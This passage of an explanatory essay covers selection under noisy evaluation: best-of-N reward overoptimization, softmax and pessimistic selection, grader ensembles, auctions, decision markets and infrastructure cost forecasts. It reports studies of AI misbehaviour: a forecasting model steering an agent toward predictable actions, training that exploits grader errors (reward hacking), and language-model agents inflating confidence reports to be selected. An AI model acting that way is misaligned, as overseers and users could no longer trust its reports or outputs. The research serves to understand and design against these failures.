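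Without zero-sum payments, the forecasting model learned to steer the agent towards predictable actions. Its forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The agent's results stopped improving at about the same point. The process reinforced itself because when the model forecast an action poorly, it could improve its score by making the agent less likely to choose that action, and it then gained less from correcting the forecast.

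Hudson tried two versions of zero-sum training. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different, competing forecasts from the same model. In both versions, accuracy kept rising across all the actions, and the agent's results kept improving. The second version goes slightly beyond Hudson's theorems because the forecasts differed, but they came from one model with the same training, so the experiment provides little evidence about subagents with substantially different information. These findings also held when the agent averaged the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable one, and when it considered only actions with above-average prospects.

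In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the agent. Removing the reward for steering reduced the behaviour, and competition against an exact copy reduced it about as much. Competition between two different forecasts reduced it faster and further, and the agent got better results. Hudson suspects that this version led the agent to try a wider range of actions, which would have exposed more of the model's false forecasts.

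## Experiments with language models

Developers often apply the maximum rule to language models' answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The grader is usually a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each answer corresponds to a plan and each score to a report. No part of the system gains when a particular answer wins, so any overestimate in the winning score comes from error rather than an incentive to exaggerate.

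### More answers, worse choices

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect early on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they selected more strongly for a trained reward model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

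The experiments measured the strength of selection as the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, this is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. The gold score initially rose with the square root of the divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak gold score depends on the grader's training data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score for any N up to 8,192 rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The same pattern held when softmax replaced the maximum rule, so softening the choice did not remove the need for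 a better grader.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a large N can do harm. Let ε be the grader's root-mean-square error over the model's ordinary answers. If values run from 0 to 1, the average loss compared with some better way of answering is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

C is large if the model rarely writes answers like the better ones. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the grader badly overrates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow roughly as ε√N.

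For example, suppose 99% of a model's answers have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the grader scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but the grader gives them a score of 1. The table shows the average true value of the chosen answer.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0.45 |
| Maximum rule, 10 answers | 0.74 |
| Maximum rule, 100 answers | 0.33 |
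| Maximum rule, 1,000 answers | 0.00 |
| Softmax with β = 7, very many answers | 0.67 |

The maximum rule encounters a worthless answer only about 10% of the time when choosing among ten answers, but almost always when choosing among 1,000. Softmax at β = 7, which is close to the best sharpness for a very large sample, picks a worthless answer 11% of the time. It therefore protects an agent that has generated too many answers, but it performs worse here than the maximum rule with a well-chosen N. This protection also depends on scores being capped at 1, because softmax does not protect against heavy-tailed errors.

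The same error can accumulate when a system uses the winner as its next starting point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems in which a language model proposes changes and the system adopts those that test well. Suppose some of the changes each do harm of size e, and the test's error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. Among the harmful changes that appear to help, the error averages 1.53e, so the system adopts changes that look like improvements of about 0.53e on average.

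### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last step of best-of-N with softmax sampling. As N grows, the distribution of chosen answers approaches the one that training with a KL penalty aims for, in which the original probability of each possible answer is multiplied by exp(β × score) and then rescaled.

For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence from the ideal with N answers is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. At β = 2, this bound is 0.014 with 100 answers. At β = 10, reducing it even to 1 takes about 5,500 answers. The analysis does not include grader error, so it shows how closely an agent can control the softness of its choice, but not whether a softer choice is better.

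Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, added the error. When N is very large, their limit on the maximum rule's loss depends on the grader's largest error on any answer. The limit for softmax depends instead on a weighted average of squared errors,

(1/β) log E[exp(β × error²)]

in which large errors count for more as β rises. In the example with the worthless answers, this average is 0.01 when β is close to zero and 0.18 at β = 5, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Softmax pays for the reduction with an extra term proportional to 1/β, because it sometimes passes over the best answer.

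The upper limit on the loss is therefore lower for softmax than for the maximum rule if the grader makes a few errors much larger than the rest and β is neither too low nor too high. If the grader is exact, the limit is lower for the maximum rule. A lower limit for softmax does not prove that softmax chooses better, because the actual loss under either rule can be below its limit.

Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment with the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, using prompts from a dataset designed to expose unsafe behaviour. A separate language model scored the true quality of the answers. With a weak grader, quality fell at large N under the maximum rule, and softmax reduced the fall.

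### Tuning the softness

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as N increases under best-of-N, average true value can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, an agent can find the best N by a simple search.

In softmax, β sets how sharply the choice favors higher scores. A small increase in β changes the average true value in proportion to the covariance between score and true value among the answers that softmax selects. Raising β therefore helps while this covariance is positive. At the best β the covariance is zero, and beyond that point answers with higher scores are no better on average.

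A softer rule therefore helps only if average true value stops rising with the score somewhere in the range. If higher-scoring answers are always better on average, the covariance stays positive and the maximum rule is best, however noisy the grader is. This agrees with the earlier result for plans that share the same normal prior and error distribution.

Khalaf and colleagues designed a test to break this pattern. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the grader correct except on the answers it scored highest, where true value fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, softmax with the best β achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N, starting from about 50 answers.

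They then trained small graders, with 44 million parameters, on the preferences of a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true values. In some runs, true value under best-of-N rose to a peak and then fell. Softmax with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and avoided the fall. In other runs the grader was misleading throughout, and the best β was zero. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it suits an agent that can run a resource-intensive judge once for tuning but not for every decision.

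Khalaf and colleagues also found a way to approximate softmax using only the maximum rule. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are evenly distributed, it diverges from the original model by at most 0.007 more than the ideal softmax distribution with the same average score does.

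This works because picking the highest-scoring answer from a random sample is already a soft rule over all the answers the model could have written. Under best-of-10, an answer at the 90th percentile of scores beats nine other random answers 39% of the time, and one at the 95th percentile does so 63% of the time. The chance of winning rises smoothly with the answer's percentile, as it does for a subagent that can't predict its rivals' reports.

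### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which gives an answer no chance if its score is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the answer's weight rises linearly with its score. The rule resembles the piecewise linear rule of Epasto and colleagues, and it also lacks full support. Huang and colleagues call it pessimistic because it limits how much a high score can raise the chance of an answer that the model rarely writes. Softmax can multiply that chance by an exponential factor. The limit matters at large N, where the grader's errors on rare answers cause the trouble.

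In the example with worthless answers, the straight-line rule with a cutoff of 0.63 gives an average true value of 0.74, however many answers the model writes. This equals the maximum rule's result at its best N and is higher than softmax's 0.67. The straight-line rule picks a worthless answer 8% of the time, and its other choices have an average true value of 0.81. For softmax, that average is 0.76 because it gives some probability to every mediocre answer.

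The theorem behind the method covers graders for which the agent knows only the mean squared error. In the worst case, the loss from best-of-N scales as ε^(2/3), even with the optimal N, while the pessimistic rule's loss scales as ε. Ignoring other factors, an ε of 0.001 gives losses of 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. Softmax can fail to match the pessimistic rule's guarantee, whatever its sharpness. With a fixed cutoff parameter, the pessimistic rule keeps its guarantee as N grows without limit.

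Huang and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems with four graders and Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers.

| Grader, with parameters | Maximum rule, 8,192 answers | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
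| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic rule helped most with the weakest grader and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned its parameter but kept N at 8,192 for the maximum rule. They suggest that the gap between the rules would be wider on tasks where some correct answers are better than others, such as proofs.

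Other remedies keep the maximum rule and change the scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a version of best-of-N that adds a bonus for answers the original model was likely to write, so an unusual answer needs a higher score to win. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic best-of-N that works with a single existing grader and no retraining.

### Errors that softness cannot fix

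Some graders only accept or reject answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each school maths problem in a set from a model with about one billion parameters, then flipped a share of a perfect grader's verdicts at random. Accuracy fell from 77% with no verdicts flipped to 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped, 29% with 30% and 21% with 50%. The result at 50% is no better than taking a random answer, and a grader that checked only the format of the answer also gave 21%.

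The drop at 10% is large because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. If the model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, and 10% of the grader's verdicts are flipped, the grader accepts right answers amounting to 1.8% of the total and wrong answers amounting to 9.8%, so only about 16% of the accepted answers are right. A softer rule such as softmax would make this worse, because it would sometimes pick a rejected answer, which is less likely to be right than an accepted one.

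Softmax selection had a modest benefit in a test on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with graders for both safety and success. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Softmax over 75 candidates raised this rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points at moderate settings of β, but most of the gain disappeared at β = 0.5. No single β gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of grader error, so without information about how the grader fails, there is no sure way to choose how soft the rule should be.

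### Several graders

An agent can also combine several graders' scores to reduce error before it chooses. The table shows three ways to do this for two answers scored by four graders. The penalty rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Y | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

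The mean favours X, and the other two rules favour Y because they give a plan a lower score when its graders disagree. Y is the right choice if three graders have overrated X, but not if the fourth has underrated it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging more graders reduces the damage from their errors. The improvement comes from cancelling errors that differ between graders. Suppose each score is the true value plus an error that all graders share and an error specific to that grader. A shared error of 0.2 raises the mean and the minimum by 0.2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it inflates the answer's rating by the full 0.2 under all three rules. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement between graders gives no information about an error they share.

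Here all the graders share an error that affects only some answers, such as when every grader may overrate answers that are long and sound confident. In the earlier case of several plans for one oil field, by contrast, a shared error did little harm because it affected every plan equally.

Suppose ten answers are equally good. Both kinds of error are independent between answers, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum rule then overrates its choice by an average of 0.22 with one grader, 0.17 with four, and still 0.15 even with an unlimited number.

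Experiments support this account. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites earlier work in which combining graders often reduced the damage from reward hacking, especially when the graders differed before they were trained to score answers, but did not remove the errors they shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on maths problems, and its reward was the average of four language models' judgements, including its own, of whether its solutions were correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward kept rising. Training is more likely to exploit graders' errors than selection from a fixed sample is, and here it exploited errors that averaging the four judgements did not cancel out.

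Asking the same grader repeatedly can do harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. Suppose a grader accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and right answers 90% of the time. A majority vote over many calls would accept either kind almost every time, raising the acceptance rate by about two-thirds for the wrong answer but only about a ninth for right answers.

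### Models that report their own confidence

A language model can also state how likely its answer is to be right, and a system can use that number to decide which model gets a task. The number can be too high because of honest error (poor calibration) or inflation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) separates the two causes.

In Arghal and colleagues' game, an AI agent states its confidence in each task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee for every delegated task, whether it succeeds or fails, but it may lose the user's trust after a failure. They prove that honesty is not an equilibrium in the two-period version. If the user believed that agents always reported honestly, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without losing her trust.

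A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task, so poor calibration can't explain its false reports. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete, but also on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. When it predicted different payoffs for the two possible reports, it chose the one with the higher predicted payoff 95% of the time.

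On real multiple-choice maths questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. When the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game, it reported an average of 0.822, but its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096 due to poor calibration. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192, so the incentive added about as much overconfidence as poor calibration had.

The reports also became less informative. Outside the game, the model's average confidence was 0.285 higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, but inside the game the difference was only 0.139. A user who knew the average exaggeration could subtract it but could not recover the lost information.

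In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language-model agents compete for two places. Each agent had found material for a web query and reported the probability that it was relevant, and the system selected the two agents with the highest reports. The agents formed their beliefs before they learned how the system would reward them.

| Payment | Change in average report | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
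|---|---|---|
| None, agents simply report again | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Same benefit plus a quadratic score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The score cut the inflation by two-thirds, but about half of the agents still exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues explain why a score alone can't remove the incentive. An agent whose honest report falls short of the cutoff by d gains by exaggerating whenever b > ηd², where b is the value of being selected and η is the weight of the score. An agent close enough to the cutoff therefore gains by lying, however large η is. With b = 0.1 and η = 1, this applies to every agent whose honest report falls short by less than 0.32.

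This is the discontinuity that Ngo describes, and the language models in this experiment responded to it. But the experiment always used a hard cutoff, so it can't show how much a softer rule would have helped.

Evidence that language models exaggerate because of an incentive is still limited. These two experiments date from October 2026, involve few models, and describe the rewards in the prompt. They show that a model will exaggerate when told that exaggeration is rewarded, but the model may be playing the role it was given. They don't show that models try to get selected when no reward is mentioned. Poor calibration is easier to demonstrate, because that only requires comparing stated confidence with accuracy.

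### Payments and bids

Zhou and colleagues also tested payments that cancel the benefit of being selected. One was Boutilier's scheme, which pays a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. Their own scheme also charges each agent for the value its selection takes from the others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, and credits the agent if its material proves relevant. In this test the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report, but they still chose what to report.

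| Payment | Average distance from belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus a quadratic score | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Boutilier's scheme | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Scheme of Zhou and colleagues | 0.014 | 0.8% |

When agents could look up their payoffs, more of them crossed the cutoff under the plain score than in the first test, where they could not. Seeing exactly which lies would raise its payoff lets an agent exploit a flawed scheme more fully, and also leads it to report almost honestly under a sound one.

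Neither scheme needs random choice, because this system, unlike a decision market, can check material it didn't select. It checks a random sample and weights the results the way a decision market weights its scores. Checking only 10% of the material made the payments 15 to 30 times as variable.

The schemes require the system to know what being selected is worth to each agent. In calculations where a program chose the reports with the highest payoff, with a 5% error in this value the system selected the right agents in the right order only 46.5% of the time under Zhou and colleagues' scheme and about 15% of the time under Boutilier's.

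In auctions, language models do not always bid their true value, even when doing so is provably the best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in such a mechanism. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100, although the outcome was still efficient every time. Its bids averaged less than one unit below its true value, so they look more like imprecision than strategy.

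*Agora* (2026) avoids the problem by computing the bids itself. For each part of a task, it asks every eligible agent how confident it is of succeeding, calibrates that confidence, raises it to a power between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty for the money and time the agent would use. The power shrinks differences among high confidences, so a cheaper or faster agent can beat one that is only slightly more likely to succeed. If agents gained from winning tasks, they could still inflate the confidence they report.

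## Evidence from people and organisations

In the experiments with learning algorithms, most overestimates came from noise, and when language models exaggerated for gain, a prompt had told them what they could gain. Promoters of public projects and bidders have their own reasons to misreport, sometimes with billions at stake, but they differ from subagents inside one agent. An oil company keeps what it wins and bears the loss if it overpays, while a subagent has only what the agent gives it. An agent may also be able to inspect or retrain its subagents and test a payment scheme over thousands of rounds, which no government can do with its planners. People often tell the truth even when they would gain by lying, out of habit or because they don't notice the chance to lie, so their honesty is weak evidence about a subagent trained to maximise its payoff. The comparison is closer for honest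 errors, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates whoever makes them.

### Oil leases

The winner's curse became famous through oil companies. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay* traces the discovery to Alaska's 1969 sale of drilling rights, in which oil engineers found they had spent too much. Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained the effect in 1971. Thaler (1988) quotes their summary that a company that wins a tract against two or three rivals may feel fine, but one that wins against 50 should feel "ill".

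All the companies estimate the value of the same tract, and the highest estimate tends to be further above that value when more companies take part. A company with more rivals should therefore bid further below its estimate. But more rivals also make a low bid less likely to win, which tempts companies to bid closer to their estimates. A seller who takes the highest bid resembles an agent that asks many subagents to value one plan and believes the highest report.

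Teams in the American football draft, who take turns choosing new players, seem to make a similar mistake. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Thaler and Cade Massey found that the earliest picks tend to fall short of their teams' hopes. Tom Brady, the kind of star teams hope to get with the first pick, was chosen 199th.

### Coins and paper clips

The true value of an oil tract is hard to establish even afterwards. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, avoided this problem by auctioning things whose value they knew. They had 419 business students in 12 classes bid for 800 pennies, 160 nickels and two lots of paper clips with an assigned price per clip. The students did not know that each lot was worth $8.00. The highest bidder paid the bid and received the value of the lot. Students also estimated each lot's value, with a $2 prize for the closest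 estimate, and knew how many rivals they had, from 3 to 25.

Most students estimated too low, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01 and winners lost $2.01 on average. Bids rose with the bidder's own estimate, but they hardly changed with the bidder's uncertainty and did not change measurably with the number of rivals.

Bazerman and Samuelson gave their students no feedback until the end, so the students had no chance to learn. In *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989), high bidders consistently lost money in early rounds. Average profits later turned positive but remained far below what equilibrium bidding would have earned. Profits improved partly because bankruptcy removed the worst overbidders. An auction that limits subagents' bids by their wealth also relies on bankruptcy to remove overbidders, but new ones would keep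 arriving if the agent kept admitting new subagents.

Experience also helps less when there are more rivals. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) reports that experienced bidders came close to equilibrium in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes a later experiment in which the winner's curse was not serious with three to eight experienced bidders but was still significant with twelve.

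A taste for gambling does not seem to explain the losses. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, designed a two-bidder auction in which the equilibrium bid does not depend on attitudes to risk, and participants still suffered the winner's curse. Each bidder saw one part of the prize's value. For example, suppose a prize is worth the sum of two numbers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bidder sees that hers is 0.8. She expects the other number to be 0.5, for a total of 1.3. But if her rival bids by the same formula, she wins only when the other number is below 0.8. It then averages 0.4, so a prize she wins is worth 1.2 on average. She reads her own number correctly, and overvalues the prize only because she ignores that she wins only when her rival's number is lower than hers.

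### People in a decision market

In a decision market, a trader may profit by understating the value of the best plan so that the agent picks one whose forecast the trader can improve. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people do this. An automated decision-maker had the goal of drawing a black ball from one of two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. Participants recruited online saw the exact contents of both urns and then traded in a separate market for each urn. The prices served as forecasts of the chance of drawing black.

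In the first experiment, each participant traded alone against an automated market maker for eight rounds under one of four rules. The soft rule was a logit rule, which is the same as softmax when there are two options. The third column shows how often the worse urn ended up with the higher price, and the last column shows how often the rule itself led to the worse urn.

| Rule | Participants | Worse urn has the higher price | Worse urn chosen |
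|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Choose an urn at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Soft rule | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Maximum rule | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Teschner and colleagues made manipulation as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half the applicants for failing a test on the rules and displayed the expected payoff in each market. Manipulation would have paid under the maximum rule in about half the rounds, and it earned about five times as much as honest trading on average.

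Teschner and colleagues measured manipulation by its effect on prices instead of counting manipulators. In rounds where manipulation was profitable, the combined error of the two prices was about 33 points when the agent drew from both urns, and about 6 points higher under either the maximum rule or the soft rule. In the other rounds, the rule made no significant difference. Their regression implies that, halfway through a session, manipulation where it was profitable raised the share of rounds in which the worse urn had the higher price from about 19% to 27%. They attribute this to a select group of participants. On trial runs, the researchers themselves felt tempted to trade honestly, though they knew how to manipulate the market.

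The soft rule did not reduce manipulation, and the agent chose worse because it often went against the prices. The experiment did not test the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed, which also divides each score by the probability of the choice. As the experiment is described, traders gained or lost only according to the ball drawn from the chosen urn. The rule was also very soft, since 40.2% is what the agent would get by picking the lower-priced urn about a third of the time. But even a soft rule that eliminated manipulation, cutting the 21.5% to 18.9%, would have to follow the higher price about 95% of the time to match the maximum rule.

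In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs, so a partner could push a manipulated price back and leave the manipulator with a loss. Prices were at least as accurate under the maximum rule as when the agent chose at random. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but their data do not quite support that. In rounds where manipulation paid, the estimated effect on the combined error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the effect could still be as large as in the first experiment.

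None of these participants cared which urn the agent chose. When traders do have an outside stake, the evidence is mixed. Teschner and colleagues cite one experiment in which manipulators could not distort prices and another in which they misled observers. They also describe a real political forecasting exchange that froze its prices once a month to award cash prizes. Traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, until the exchange switched to a random closing time.

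Distrust can also cause harm. In the experiments reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none.

### Large public projects

Promoters of railways and bridges usually do have an outside stake. The best-known data on their forecasts come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he wrote with Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo, cites a study of 20 countries in which nine out of ten major projects went over budget. In another study, 44 urban rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and a quarter of them cost at least 60% more. Ridership was at least 70% below forecast for a quarter of the projects. According to *Does Infrastructure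 Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016), which draws on Flyvbjerg's data from 258 transport projects, overruns have become neither rarer nor smaller in 70 years.

Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, argues that competition for approval favours the worst projects. Understating costs and overstating benefits makes a project look good on paper, so the projects that look best tend to have the most distorted forecasts and, later, the largest cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) supports this with interviews of British officials, planners and consultants, one of whom said it was all about "passing the test" of approval. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) quotes the transport researcher Martin Wachs, who pointed out that the firms making the forecasts often benefit if the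 project goes ahead.

Such a promoter resembles a subagent that receives a prize whenever the agent carries out its plan and is never penalised for a false report, since taxpayers cover the overrun. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) argues that many projects have benefits that justify their costs on honest figures, and rejects the defence some people offer, that nothing would get built without such misreporting.

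### Could honest errors explain the overruns?

Part of Flyvbjerg's case for deception is that honest mistakes should produce errors scattered around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that this is true of all proposals taken together but not of the ones that get built, which are subject to the optimizer's curse. They prove that if forecasts are unbiased and have some influence on approval, approved projects disappoint on average, even when approval also depends on politics and chance. Requiring a higher forecast payoff increases both the average disappointment and the average payoff of the chosen projects.

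To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, cost overruns and benefit shortfalls averaged about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, they averaged about 30%. When Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool and selected only a tenth of it, a standard deviation of 40% produced cost overruns of almost 40%. For comparison, average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0 to 50%.

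The simulation shows that honest errors could produce most of the observed range, but it doesn't show that they did. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

Forecasts for rejected projects would help to show whether overestimation comes from selection or from biased forecasts. If planners are honest and unbiased, these forecasts should be slightly too pessimistic on average, because projects with overly pessimistic forecasts are more likely to be rejected. If promoters inflate their forecasts, even those for rejected projects could be too optimistic. Nobody observes what a rejected project would have cost, but independent experts could estimate the costs of a random sample of proposals before anyone chooses among them. If the promoters' cost estimates were systematically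 lower than the experts', that would point to inflation or sincere optimism, because selection cannot produce a gap in a random sample drawn before the choice.

Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses data only from completed projects. If errors add to the true payoff, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out better, because a good project can win approval without an error in its favour. But the same pattern would appear if every promoter also inflated their estimate by the same amount, so the test can confirm that selection contributes to overestimation but can't rule out deception.

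Comparing forecasters with different stakes is more informative. A British government review of 50 large procurement projects found an average overrun of 47% under traditional contracts and 1% where private investors took on much of the risk. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, attributes the difference to those investors having little reason to submit biased forecasts. But the review also credited the greater care that such contracts require, which would reduce honest errors too. Only 11 of the 50 projects used this type of contract.

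The size of an overrun also depends on when the cost was forecast. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish projects from their first inclusion in a national plan. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average before construction was ready to start, but half of the projects rose by 20% or less, so a minority with very large increases accounts for much of the average. For 276 projects completed between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the estimate at the go-ahead decision by only 4% on average. Chapman also found a typical overrun of 2.7% in Swedish road projects, and argues that the good results of Swedish road and rail investments cast doubt on the idea that deception is endemic.

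Low cost overruns at the final stage do not show that projects were chosen on accurate estimates, because the choice is made earlier. Eliasson found that Sweden rarely drops a project once it has entered the plan, even if its cost rises sharply. Projects are therefore chosen on the early, uncertain estimate, before the accurate one is available. He doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans the projects, has any reason to understate their costs, but outsiders who would benefit from the projects do.

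His study also points to a cause besides error and inflation. Once a project is safe from cancellation, its managers have less reason to save money, and landowners and municipalities whose cooperation it needs can demand expensive additions. The forecast may have been right for the original plan, but the plan has changed. A subagent that could alter its plan after winning control would create the same problem.

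### Correcting forecasts by past results

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate accordingly. Based on Flyvbjerg's data, a rail project's estimate needs to be raised by 40% to give an even chance of staying within budget, and by 68% to give a 90% chance. Like Bayesian shrinkage, this method uses other cases to correct the current one, but the forecaster measures the size of the typical error directly, so the correction covers both honest error and the deliberate understating of costs in past estimates.

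Britain made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. Park compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with those in the earlier government review, and found that the average overrun had fallen from 38% to 5%. Of the British projects, 62% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 50% chance of doing so. In the United States, which had not adopted the method, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

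These results show that British budgets became more realistic on average, but not that projects became cheaper or that the government chose better ones. If a project with an estimate of 100 ends up costing 138, raising the estimate to 131 reduces the overrun to 5% without changing anything else. Individual forecasts remained poor, and the standard deviation of overruns was 40 percentage points in Britain and 27 in the United States. The earlier review covered public procurement in general, while nearly all of Park's British projects were roads. Park counted only completed projects and measured overruns from the end of the design stage, which leaves out the period when Swedish costs rose most.

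Flyvbjerg expected the method to achieve little where forecasts are wrong for political reasons. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who originated the idea with Amos Tversky, told Park it should also work against deliberate distortion, provided an independent body checks the forecasts. How well it works depends largely on whether promoters adapt. A promoter who knows the government will add 40% and wants a corrected estimate of 100 only has to submit about 71.

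The most recent assessment, *Reference class forecasting* by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), reviews 61 articles and finds generally positive but mixed results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, while a study in Iceland found no urgent need for it because existing forecasts were already good. A long-term study of one large Danish project found no improvement in its estimates. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have prevented some bad investments but also blocked some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several papers that warn that sponsors may submit low estimates because they expect the correction. Tests on completed projects cannot detect this, because the sponsors did not expect a correction when they prepared their estimates.

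As Eliasson points out, the method also does not change the ranking of projects of the same type, because it adds the same percentage to each one. The project with the most understated cost therefore still looks cheapest. The method can help in choosing between types, for example if railways tend to run further over budget than roads.

A second opinion can correct the estimate for each project individually. Eliasson cites research from Norway, where overruns fell sharply after the government introduced external checks of early cost estimates. He also recommends investigating more projects than the government can afford to build, and dropping those that turn out worse than expected. This would weaken the incentive to submit a flattering first estimate, since a promoter would have to defend it against better information later. The main obstacles are the expense of planning projects that never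 get built and the anger of voters who lose a project they thought they had been promised. An agent with subagents would also have to spend resources on plans it never carries out, but it would not face angry voters.

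## Arguments about how agents should be built

A promoter can make a railway proposal look better by knowingly understating its cost. A promoter who knows how officials score proposals can also do this with only honest figures, by designing a railway that the scoring method overvalues. For example, if the method counts the minutes passengers save but ignores noise, a fast and very noisy line scores too well.

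In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent exposes itself to the same problem if it searches all possible plans for the one with the highest evaluation. If some plans fool the evaluation, the search will find them.

### Searching for the grader's errors

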